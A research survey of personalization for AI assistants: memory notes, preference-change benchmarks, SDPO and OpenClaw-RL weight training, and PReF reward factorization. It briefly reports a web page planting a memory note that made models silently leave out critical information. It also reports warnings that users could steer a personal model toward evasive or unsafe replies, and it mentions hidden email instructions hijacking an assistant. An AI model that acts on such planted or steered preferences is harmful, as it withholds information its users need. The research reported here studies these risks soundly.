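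Here $p_u$ is roughly how often this user welcomes interruptions overall, and $\kappa$, which the researchers set to 2.5, controls how strongly that overall rate counts. Suppose $p_u$ is 1% and the only piece of feedback for 9:00 to 9:30 favoured speaking. The raw rate would be 100%, but the formula gives 1.025/3.5, or about 29%. If the next nine pieces of feedback all favour silence, the estimate falls to 1.025/12.5, or about 8%.

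EOPA makes a similar estimate from activities, borrowing counts from past activities with similar descriptions. It combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on more feedback, and speaks if the total passes a threshold that it adjusts to the user. A language model writes the message only after the total passes that threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 simulated users over 14 simulated days, with a decision every two and a half minutes. A language model had labelled the right moments to speak, about 1.1% of the 160,632 decisions. EOPA found 41% of those moments, and about a quarter of its interruptions were well timed. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.46. The best competing system, which wrote itself lessons from past feedback, scored 10.66. Most of EOPA's improvement came in the first four days.

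EOPA's daily update took 0.39 seconds, compared with 11.41 for that style of verbal reflection, because EOPA only adjusts counts and a few settings. Its F1 score was 27.30 with feedback on a randomly chosen 75% of decisions, 25.56 with 50%, and 13.35 with 25%.

But even the 25% condition assumes a generous amount of feedback, about 90 pieces a day, while the office worker supplies twenty corrections. Some of the 90 concern moments when the assistant stayed silent, which a real user would seldom think to rate. A tally also works much better for a yes-or-no choice than for the wording of a letter.

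### Memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. *Saved memories* stay until the user deletes them, and OpenAI recommends them for anything ChatGPT should always remember. A separate setting lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. It doesn't retain every detail from them, and the information it takes can change as it updates its assessment of what is useful.

Deleting something completely can take more than one step. If a user deletes a chat, any memory saved from it remains, so the user has to delete both. Turning saved memories off doesn't erase existing ones. When a user turns off the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats stay in the user's history.

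A guide by AI Toolbox, which its publisher checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, describes further controls. Depending on their account, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, mark a topic so that ChatGPT won't mention it again, and see which sources contributed to a personalized reply. But the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and a temporary chat may use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. So users can inspect their saved memories fairly well, but not everything that affects the replies.

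### What a readable note leaves open

Users who can read a note may still be unable to predict its effects. Suppose an assistant has recorded that someone bought jasmine tea. It could mention the purchase when asked, recommend similar teas, or treat jasmine tea as a lasting preference. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes an editor that gives the user separate control over each of these uses. An explicit preference has twelve settings and a one-off choice has six, because the editor never lets a one-off choice count as a lasting preference. The user can preview a setting's effects to check that they have understood it.

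*HabitusMem* (2026) builds similar distinctions into the notes, with fields for where a preference applies and whether it is still active. In one test, the user buys jasmine tea as a birthday present for their sister, and the note should record it as a gift. The model can read a restriction from these fields but may still not follow it.

A stored note can also do harm when the model follows it too closely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers can make a model leave out critical information without telling the user. This happened whether the user had stated the preference, the model had inferred it, or a web page had planted it in memory. The planted preference had the largest effect.

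In the same study, such notes arose easily. During an unrelated chat about something like organizing a garage, the user remarked that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of runs produced a note about this, compared with at most 5% when the user didn't make the remark. With a note of this kind in memory, three of the models omitted critical information 7 to 12 percentage points more often than with irrelevant notes. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to write short emails could drop a payment deadline from a letter to a client. The office worker could find the note in the memory store, but would have little reason to look for it.

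### Preferences without words, and notes that go unread

Some preferences are hard to describe. The office worker may recognize a curt letter without being able to say what makes it curt. A memory system can partly overcome this, since CIPHER writes the description itself and EOPA doesn't need one. It could also store examples of good letters for the model to imitate, but in Gao and colleagues' email test, copying past edits into the context helped little or not at all. That test used GPT-4 in 2024, and examples may help newer models more. The difficulty of describing preferences is still one reason some researchers want to train a user's values into the weights.

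The right note may also never reach the model. Similar wording is an imperfect guide to relevance, so a search based on an invitation to a client's anniversary party could easily return notes about emails to friends. Developers could avoid the search by putting the user's whole history into the context, but the model may then overlook the relevant remark among months of conversation.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish failing to find a preference from finding it but missing that it has changed. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. A hidden record tracks each user's preferences, which change after certain life events. The user mentions the event but not the new preference.

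In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup asks to be comforted with stories and imagery. She later announces that she is running for city council, and her preference in the hidden record changes to step-by-step plans. When she asks for a boost of confidence before a debate, the model must pick the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Most scored no better than the 20% expected from guessing. When models answered wrongly about a preference that had changed, they chose the old preference more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The pattern held for shorter and longer histories, so Li and colleagues concluded that the main problem was keeping track of changes, not searching a long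 text.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, which left about 9%. This removes questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favours questions whose right answer looks wrong at first sight. Even a close friend, moreover, might not infer from someone's run for office that they now wanted to be comforted with a plan.

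Dedicated memory systems may do better. *CAPTURE* (2026) reports that its own system, which is meant to distinguish real changes of preference from planted ones, revised beliefs with 78% accuracy on HorizonBench. Recency RAG, a simpler system, reached 79%. CAPTURE's system was better at resolving contradictions, scoring 72% against 58%. These measures differ from Li and colleagues' overall score, so they don't show that the problem is solved.

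### When an event implies the change

A December 2026 paper gives the clearest evidence on implied changes, because it compares models with people. The details come from Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a summary on an AI-written news site, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

The researchers tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were almost always right when a user said outright that a preference had changed, but when an event only implied the change, they were right 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, well below chance. People who answered the same questions scored 93.3%. On the strictly unambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%. The human scores suggest that these questions, unlike some in HorizonBench, had answers that an ordinary reader could work out.

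Barlark reports that difficulty with long contexts didn't explain the problem, and that giving the models more time to reason didn't solve it. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't.

Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points. So the models could often make the inference but treated the original statement as binding in the evaluation, perhaps because it looked like a test of whether they remembered the statement. However, the conversational framing also led models to override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

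Keeping outdated notes and revising notes too freely are both serious errors for a personal assistant. If a colleague leaves to join a client's firm, the user's next email to them should probably be formal. An assistant that learns of the move from the inbox may still follow its old note and write "hey, quick one". But if it revises notes too freely, one formal email to a colleague during a dispute could make all later drafts stiff.

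Preferences can also lapse without any clear event. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) drew on a million records of real people's online activity and found that a sudden burst of interest could be a short-term need, curiosity about some event, or the start of something lasting. In its tests, models often failed by building a reply around an expired interest, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise. The paper recommends that notes record how recent a preference is, what evidence counts against it, and when to stop using it.

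When the evidence for revising a note is weak, an assistant could ask the user first. CAPTURE has this option but couldn't use it on HorizonBench, because the simulated users there don't answer questions. PAHF also asks, but mainly when it finds no relevant note. To catch the colleague's move, it would also have to ask when something in the user's life had made an existing note doubtful.

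## Retraining the model's weights for each user

A note in a memory store helps only if the user or the model puts the preference into words, the software finds the note, and the model follows it. Training the user's feedback into the model's weights avoids these steps. The weights affect every reply, so the software has nothing to look up. An office worker who can't explain what makes a letter curt might still teach an assistant to stop writing curt letters. But the user can no longer read what the assistant has learned, and somebody has to pay for the training.

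### The case for changing the weights

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) complains that when a user explains a mistake to a language model, the explanation never reaches the weights, so an hour spent correcting the model is "an hour down the drain". Users therefore learn not to bother correcting it, though errors would become rarer over time if every correction lasted.

Memory systems already save corrections, so the case for retraining can't rest on that alone. Gwern considers written instructions a clumsy substitute, because each one takes up context and may backfire. The essay also makes the stronger claim that examples in the context mostly help a model find a kind of task it already learned in training, so more examples won't help if its training never covered what the user wants. The evidence is mostly personal experience with a chatbot that still can't write like Gwern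 when given 100,000 tokens of Gwern's writing. But Gwern also blames RLHF for giving chatbots one fixed personality, which could explain the failure just as well.

A "guardian angel" is a proposed model that would train on everything a person has written, keep training as they use it, and ask them when it is unsure. It would imitate that person's values and preferences instead of acting as a general-purpose assistant. Gwern speculates that it would also be harder to hijack with instructions hidden in an email, since it would have no more reason to obey them than its user would. In summer 2026, Gwern was exploring a first prototype, a model with fewer than 100 billion weights trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text.

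The AI company Thinking Machines takes a similar view in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, arguing that the values of a person or organization "must be encoded in the model weights". Conveying them only through a prompt, the company argues, changes the surface of the model's behaviour but not its deeper habits. It adds that much of what people know about their work is local, unspoken and always changing. For example, a shopkeeper who rearranges a display is using knowledge that nobody could write into a database.

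Thinking Machines offers no experiments to support its claim, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because it builds tools for customizing models. Researchers could test the claim by giving one copy of a model written notes on a user's feedback, training another copy on the same feedback, and comparing the two.

### Company models first

Engram, a startup that launched in 2026, trains adapters on its customers' private information. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin say that they are training one model per team and that their partners include Notion and Microsoft. Engram wants each model to know how a company does things as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

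A team's model would give the office worker and all their colleagues the same drafts, so it fails the test of specificity. Biderman says the method would also suit individuals, but that teams keep more context and collect it in a more disciplined way. Lin hopes everyone will eventually have their own model.

Their most specific claim is about how many tokens training saves. Biderman says a trained model can need a hundredth as many because it doesn't have to reread documents. He also describes questions that it could answer in 100 tokens where a leading model would use 100,000, a thousand times as many. He gave no test results for either figure. The saving would also depend on how much the model has to read. If the office worker's notes come to 2,000 tokens, adding them to twenty drafts a day uses 40,000 tokens, far less than a company's agents use when they search its files all day.

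Biderman and Lin say nobody has yet worked out what belongs in the weights and what belongs in notes. Biderman's examples are last year's hotel room number, which a person should write down if they need it at all, and a home password, which is worth memorizing for a few years. Facts that change often are hard to train into weights.

Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that First Person Labs, another startup in this area, was seven months old and believed models could become more personal than they are with ChatGPT's memory or the notes Claude Code keeps. That belief is compatible with either training the weights or writing better notes.

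### Training on the user's own text

The simplest way to train a personal model is *dynamic evaluation*, which continues a language model's original training while the model is in use. The model predicts the next token of the user's text, sees the actual token, and adjusts its weights to make that token more likely:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta_t}(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

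Here $\theta_t$ is the current weights, $w_t$ is the actual token, $w_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the office worker's emails to colleagues go straight from "Hi Sam" to the point. A model that assigns high probability to a pleasantry there will predict badly at first, and training on each email will lower that probability a little.

Gwern describes dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights, as the standard way to get the best predictions from the language models of the 2010s, and says it also works on modern ones. These adjustments can make up for a smaller model or less context. They help most with people whose writing is unlike the model's original training data.

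The method learns from what the user writes but not from what they reject. If the user deletes a greeting from the assistant's draft before sending it, the training text doesn't show that the greeting was ever there. And if the user is in a hurry and sends a draft unchanged, the assistant trains on its own prose as if the user had written it.

Dynamic evaluation seems better suited to style than to facts. Jack Morris of Engram warns in *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026) that training a model only to predict a company's documents doesn't give it usable knowledge. The model can learn to predict them almost perfectly and still produce broken output, and it can answer a question only if the documents contain that exact question and its answer. Gwern also accepts that a model usually uses a text better when it is in the context than when it is in the training data.

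Both recommend creating more varied training material, such as paraphrases and questions with answers. In one method that Morris describes, a model writes questions and answers with the documents in its context, then trains to give those answers without the documents. But Engram's early results stopped improving no matter how much data the company generated. Morris said that better techniques exist but didn't describe them.

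### Learning from the user's next message

The same approach works for corrections. A model that has just read a complaint can usually produce the reply it should have given, so it can act as a teacher for the version of itself that hasn't read the complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Distillation* trains one model to match another's predictions, and in self-distillation both are the same model.

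SDPO takes five steps:

1. The model writes a reply $y$ to the conversation so far, $x$. The software records the probability of each token at the moment the model chose it.
2. The user answers with a message $o$, such as "too casual for a client".
3. The software adds $o$ to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
4. The model goes through its old reply again, without writing a new one, and computes how probable each token would have been if it had known $o$.
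5. The software compares the two probabilities for each token and adjusts the weights.

The training signal for each token is the change in the logarithm of its probability. If token $i$ had the probability $p_i$ at first and $q_i$ once the model knew $o$, the signal is

$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the draft to the client began with "Hey" and later used the word "regarding".

| Token | Probability at first | Probability knowing the complaint | Signal |
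|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.6 | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79 |
| "regarding" | 0.2 | 0.5 | ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ +0.92 |

Training makes "Hey" less likely and "regarding" more likely in similar situations. The user typed five words and never mentioned either token.

The logarithm follows from the goal of the training, which is to make the model's ordinary predictions match its predictions in hindsight. Let $p(v)$ be the ordinary probability of a possible next token $v$, and let $q(v)$ be its probability in hindsight, which stays fixed during the update. A standard measure of the gap between them is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

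$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

To shrink $D$, the software needs to know how it changes with the weights. Differentiating gives two sums:

$$\nabla_\theta D = \sum_v \nabla_\theta p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla_\theta p(v)$$

The second sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Since $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, the direction that reduces $D$ is

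$$-\nabla_\theta D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\;\nabla_\theta \log p(v)$$

This is an average over the tokens the model might have written. The token it did write is a random draw from $p$, so the software can use that token alone and still get the right update on average. That token contributes $A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y_i)$ to the update.

The COACH robots learned by a rule of the same form, because dividing a probability's gradient by the probability gives the gradient of its logarithm. In COACH, a person's key press supplied one number for a whole action, whereas SDPO uses the model to turn a single sentence of feedback into a separate number for every token, based on which words the sentence was about.

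Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at these signals for 24 exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got strongly negative signals. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero, so an unrelated message changes the model very little.

They also argue that, under idealized assumptions about users and models, SDPO implicitly maximizes how much the user likes the replies. Even under those assumptions, the average signal for a whole reply equals how much the user likes it minus a second term that also depends on the reply. A reply can therefore score higher without pleasing the user more, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

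In the email example, a written note can state that the correction applies only to clients. With SDPO, the scope depends on which situations the network treats as similar, so the correction might change only client emails, or it might make notes to colleagues stiff as well. The personalization tests leave this question open because each simulated user's preferences applied to everything.

### SDPO's results with simulated users

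In the main personalization test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote summaries for a simulated user who wanted short, casual text suitable for a beginner. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, simulated the user and also judged the results on 256 new prompts.

After 50 interactions, the trained model's win rate against the original was above 85%, and after 200 it was above 95%. The software updated the weights in batches of 16, so 50 interactions produced about three updates. The office worker, who makes twenty corrections a day, would reach 50 on the third day. But the simulated user reacted to every reply and commented only on style, while the worker's corrections would cover many matters.

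Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared SDPO with the original model given a full written description of the user's preferences. SDPO matched and sometimes beat that model without seeing the description. They suggest that interaction can reveal preferences that are hard to express in a prompt. Another possible explanation is that the same model played the user and the judge, so SDPO could learn details of that model's interpretation that weren't in the description. The judge also had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so a summary could win despite factual errors.

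In another test, the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, for example from a short, casual style to a detailed, professional one. The model soon reversed what it had learned, but this user openly objected to the old style. The models that did badly on HorizonBench had a harder task, because they had to infer a change of preference from an event in the user's life.

A third test ran for 1,500 interactions with Qwen3-8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the user and the judge. The user began with one preference and added another after every 500 interactions. The three preferences were for no emojis, no filler such as "Good question", and direct answers with little formatting. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. All three call for plainer replies, so this was a fairly easy test of whether learning new preferences makes the model lose old ones.

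SDPO has also been tested on real people's feedback, but only on feedback pooled from many people. Kleine Buening and colleagues used it to train models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 user follow-ups. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. When the team instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in those conversations, its win rate fell to 18.9%. Imitation hurt because some of the replies came from older, weaker models, but SDPO could still learn from how people had reacted to them.

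Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking replies, and that someone could deliberately steer a personal model, over many conversations, towards unsafe behaviour. SDPO can't distinguish harmful lessons from harmless ones. As a possible safeguard, the researchers suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback.

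### Verdicts and hints

SDPO relies on the model to work out what a user's message implies. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge model to state explicitly what the message implies. The system trains OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers, using whatever follows the agent's action as feedback, including the user's replies, error messages and test results.

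The judge produces two kinds of signal. For the *evaluative* signal, it votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. A user who has to ask again counts as dissatisfied. The *directive* signal is a hint about what to do differently, which the judge writes only if the feedback contains a real correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The model then scores its old reply again with the hint in its context, much as in SDPO.

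The two signals complement each other. "Thanks, looks good" shows approval but contains no correction, while a specific complaint carries much more information than a single number can. OpenClaw-RL adds the two signals with equal weight.

A bad hint can push the model towards text it would almost never write, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. The judge writes several hints, and the software picks the one that changes the model's list of most likely tokens the least. The software also caps the change in log-probability that it counts for each token. They used a cap of 1 for personal agents, which would reduce the −1.79 for "Hey" to −1 and leave the +0.92 for "regarding" unchanged.

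The user's device, the model server, the judge and the trainer run independently, so the user can keep working while the judge assesses earlier replies and the trainer updates the weights. The trainer makes an update after every 16 samples.

The tests used three simulated users, all dealing with school maths problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each session began with a request that didn't mention these preferences. The system passed once its first reply had satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took, for this system and for two that store what they learn outside the weights.

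| Method | One model per user | One model for all three users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, both signals | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Verdicts only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee (memory) | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Retraining and memory tie in the first column, which describes learning from one person. Wang and colleagues emphasize the second column, where retraining wins clearly. Retraining was faster than Mem0 for the teaching assistant (11.8 sessions against 16.0) but slower for the student (19.2 against 13.4), a difference that is lost in the averages.

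Sharing a model probably worked because the three users had different jobs. Each request showed whether the task was doing homework or grading it, so the model could learn all three preferences without identifying the user. Two office workers who want opposite styles for the same kind of email would give a shared model conflicting feedback.

The test's preferences also suited memory systems well. For example, it counted a grading reply as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, a rule that fits in a one-line note. The test doesn't show how the methods compare on preferences that are hard to describe, where the case for retraining is strongest.

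### Notes against adapters on the same feedback

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison more directly. Its desktop assistant, Coco, watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. Coco counts an offer as right if the user accepts it and wrong if the user rejects it. Feedback on offers alone could teach Coco to stay silent, so it also looks back for moments when it said nothing and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help.

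Coco's model writes a corrected version of each wrong decision. One version of Coco trains a LoRA adapter on these examples. The other uses them to revise a list of written rules in its prompt where its predictions were wrong.

The researchers tested them on recordings of computer use, with a language model deciding when each of four imaginary users would want help. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four users and converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

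| Model | No adaptation | True user description supplied | Written rules | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19 | 39 | 48 | 46 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 18 | 27 | 43 | 31 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 12 | 28 | 32 | 35 |

The written rules and the adapter both beat a model that had the true description of the user. On average, written rules did better on the two Qwen models and the adapter did better on Nemotron, but these averages depend heavily on single users. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the adapter was ahead for three of the four users but far behind for the one who wanted the most automation. With Nemotron, written rules were ahead for three of the four, and the adapter had the higher average because of one very high score. Written rules did better in eight of the twelve combinations of model and user.

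Ten real users also tried Coco on their own work for a week. An approximate F1 score, based on their ratings, dismissals and requests for help, rose from 20 to 52. Six of the ten got no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six had received one by the end of the week. The study had no comparison group, and it would not have counted moments when someone wanted help but didn't ask. It also tested only the version with written rules, so it doesn't show how well an adapter learns from a real person.

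When one of the researchers used Coco for a week, its rules became steadily more specific. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but stayed silent when they were only scrolling. Few people would think to state such a context-dependent preference in advance, yet Coco captured it in words. That weakens the argument that such preferences have to be trained into the weights, at least for deciding when to interrupt.

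### What a private adapter costs

Storage is the smallest expense in retraining a model for each user. A LoRA adapter leaves each large grid of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids to it. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 1/256 as many. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so at the same ratio its adapter would take up about 63 megabytes. Adapters for a million users would take up about 63 terabytes, compared with 16,000 terabytes for a million full copies of the model.

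The cost of running the models is harder to reduce. Answering many users at once with the same weights saves money. With adapters, users can still share the main model, but the server has to load each active user's adapter and apply it only to that user's requests. If each user has a fully retrained model, they can't share weights at all. Gwern suggests that early customers might each need their own graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models.

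Gwern's rule of thumb is that training a model on a text takes at least three times as much computation as having the model only read it, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions. Updating after every token would take even more, because models save their intermediate calculations on the text they have already read, and each change to the weights makes those calculations out of date. Gwern expects that reusing slightly outdated calculations would do little harm. SDPO and OpenClaw-RL largely avoid the problem by updating in batches.

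Gwern also proposes keeping several models per user, since disagreement between them would show when to ask a question. If each model costs more than three times as much as a frozen one, three would cost more than nine times as much, though Gwern's figure is more than six. Gwern tells designers to plan for over $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and to sell first to people such as chief executives and researchers. The essay cites an estimate that AI systems become about three times more efficient each year. If prices fell at that rate, a $1,000-a-month service would cost about $110 a month two years later.

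An email assistant should need a far smaller budget than Gwern's, which is for a system that works for its user around the clock and trains on billions of tokens. Twenty corrected drafts a day, at 200 tokens each, come to 4,000 tokens of training text.

Training an adapter also requires access to the model's weights. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Biderman says Engram could work with companies that keep their weights private, but that open models are easier. Since Gwern puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones, a user may have to choose between a weaker model trained on their feedback and a stronger one that only reads notes about them.

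### When the base model is replaced

Unlike written notes, an adapter works only with the model it modifies, so developers have to rebuild it after each release. Biderman argues that people who put all their effort into writing better prompts and notes for a model would do better to wait for the next release. The same may be true of people who train personal adapters.

Gwern's solution is to keep the user's history permanently and treat the trained weights as disposable. The software keeps a log of everything relevant, including requests, replies, corrections and answers to questions, and only adds to the end of it. When a new model comes out, the developers train it on the log.

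The work on SDPO offers some evidence that this could succeed. The Qwen models improved after training on 14,000 real conversations in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies, so one model can learn from people's reactions to another. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the result only approximates training on a model's own replies. A new model may also learn little from a log of complaints about an old model's habits if it doesn't share them. And the conversations improved the models' general helpfulness, which isn't evidence that one person's preferences would carry over to a new model.

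The order of the log also matters. If the office worker preferred long emails in spring and short ones in autumn, SDPO's reversal test suggests that training in order should leave the new model with the autumn preference. Coco's adapter training shuffles its examples, and shuffling a log from both seasons would make the two preferences conflict during training.

A full log also lets developers make an adapter forget a remark. They would have to delete the remark from the log, an exception to the rule of only adding to it, and train a new adapter on what was left. Until the user asks for that, the log holds almost everything they have ever told the assistant, so Gwern wants it kept on dedicated, tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections.

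## Using data from many people to adapt quickly to one

When a private model is retrained for one person, everything it learns about their taste has to come from that person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that fitting a separate reward model normally takes thousands of judgements, which few users will give. But people's tastes overlap, so data from others can reduce how much a new user has to supply. If data from a thousand other people shows that preferences between emails differ mainly over length, formality and warmth, the new user's answers only have to determine three numbers, one for each quality.

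A few answers from one person can be enough, but only because other people's answers have already ruled out most of the possibilities. In tests with simulated users, PReF, a system Shenfeld and colleagues built on this idea, needed only about 1/25 as many answers from a new user as a separate reward model did to predict that user's choices equally well. Film recommenders use the same principle when they draw on the ratings of similar viewers.

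### Splitting a preference into features and weights

PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) divides a reward model into two parts. The shared part, $\phi(x,y)$, takes a request $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a short list of scores called features. The personal part, $\lambda$, is the user vector, which lists how much one user likes or dislikes each feature. The reward is the product of the two:

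$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot \phi(x,y) = \lambda_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_J\phi_J(x,y)$$

PReF learns its features from people's comparisons, so developers don't have to choose them in advance. Developers record who made each comparison and arrange the results in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies. The method assumes that a few patterns explain most of the table. PReF finds rough versions of those patterns with a standard matrix technique, then adjusts the features and each person's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction, so the choices alone can't determine their scale, and PReF also penalizes large weights. When the researchers later asked GPT-4 to describe the features, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

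Recording who made each choice matters. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a nearly identical design from Google DeepMind. As a shortcut, they also tried training an ordinary reward model on pooled choices, without recording who made each one, and then refitting only its last layer for each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged, apparently because pooled data does not train the model to keep the features on which people disagree.

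### Fitting a new user

Once training has fixed the features, the user vector is the only unknown. Let $\Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between two replies' features. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the user prefers the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\cdot\Delta}}$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of known numbers. Here the outcome is the user's choice, the known numbers are the feature differences, and the weights are the user vector. It is quick to fit, and with a penalty on large weights it has a single best solution. Learning the features and vectors together is harder because training can get stuck on a poor solution.

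Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality. A brief reply scores (1, 0) and a formal one scores (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1). A new user starts at $\lambda = (0, 0)$, which gives each reply a probability of 0.50. The user picks the brief reply. The direction that makes this choice more probable is $(1-p)\Delta$, so a step of size 1 gives

$$\lambda = (0,0) + (1 - 0.5)\times(1,-1) = (0.5,\,-0.5)$$

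The gap between the two rewards is now 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, and the predicted probability of choosing the brief reply rises from 0.50 to about 0.73.

The new weights apply to every later email. If two drafts differ only in length, the model now predicts a 62% chance that the user will prefer the shorter one. But one choice can't show whether the user wanted brevity or disliked formality, so the step divides the credit equally between the two.

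After each answer, PReF solves the whole regression again using all the answers so far, rather than stopping at one step. It needs the penalty on large weights because, with a single answer and no penalty, larger weights would always fit better, so the weights would grow without limit.

### Choosing the next question

Asking this user about another brief reply and another formal one would teach the system little. PReF looks instead for the pair whose predicted outcome is least certain given the questions it has already asked. It summarizes those questions in a matrix:

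$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^{\top} + \beta I$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the feature difference in question $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted probability under the current weights, $\beta$ is the penalty strength and $I$ is the identity matrix. A candidate pair with difference $\Delta$ gets the score $\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta}$, which is high when earlier questions provided little information about that kind of difference.

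In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, another pair with the difference (1, −1) scores 2.0. A pair with the difference (1, 1), which sets a brief, formal reply against a long, informal one, scores 4.5, so PReF would ask about that pair. The user's answer helps tell the two explanations apart. With the same step size as before, choosing the brief, formal reply moves the weights to (1, 0), meaning the user likes brevity and doesn't mind formality. Choosing the long, informal one moves them to (0, −1), meaning the user dislikes formality and doesn't mind length.

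PReF can have a language model write two replies that differ along the direction it is testing, so it doesn't need a stock of ready-made questions. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

Other systems choose questions in a similar way. The method in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) estimates how closely a new user resembles each earlier one, then picks the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty most. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks at most five questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead speeds up the fitting, using a trained network that computes the weights from a new user's answers in one pass. All of these methods learn a user's general tastes, which is a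 separate problem from deciding whether to ask before acting on an unclear request.

The office worker might not have to answer any special questions. Each corrected draft is a comparison, because the worker evidently prefers the edited version to the original. At 20 corrections a day, they would pass 40 comparisons on the second or third day. However, the assistant can't choose these comparisons, and some would repeat what it has already learned.

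### Results with simulated users and with volunteers

A user vector can change what an assistant writes without retraining. In the simplest method, the language model writes several drafts and the software picks the one with the highest reward for that user.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as preferring short replies. After giving 5 answers, they preferred PReF's replies to those of the original model 77% of the time. This rose to 83% after 10 answers and 85% after 20. An earlier method called VPL, which uses a network to convert a user's answers into a vector, did about as well after 5 answers but stayed at 80% after 10 and 20.

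The team also tested PReF on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chose between replies from different language models. To learn shared features, PReF needs people to judge the same pairs of replies. PRISM's participants hadn't done this, so language models playing the participants supplied the missing judgements. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF distinguished preferred from rejected replies 10% to 15% better than a single shared reward model, both on PRISM and with the 84 simulated users.

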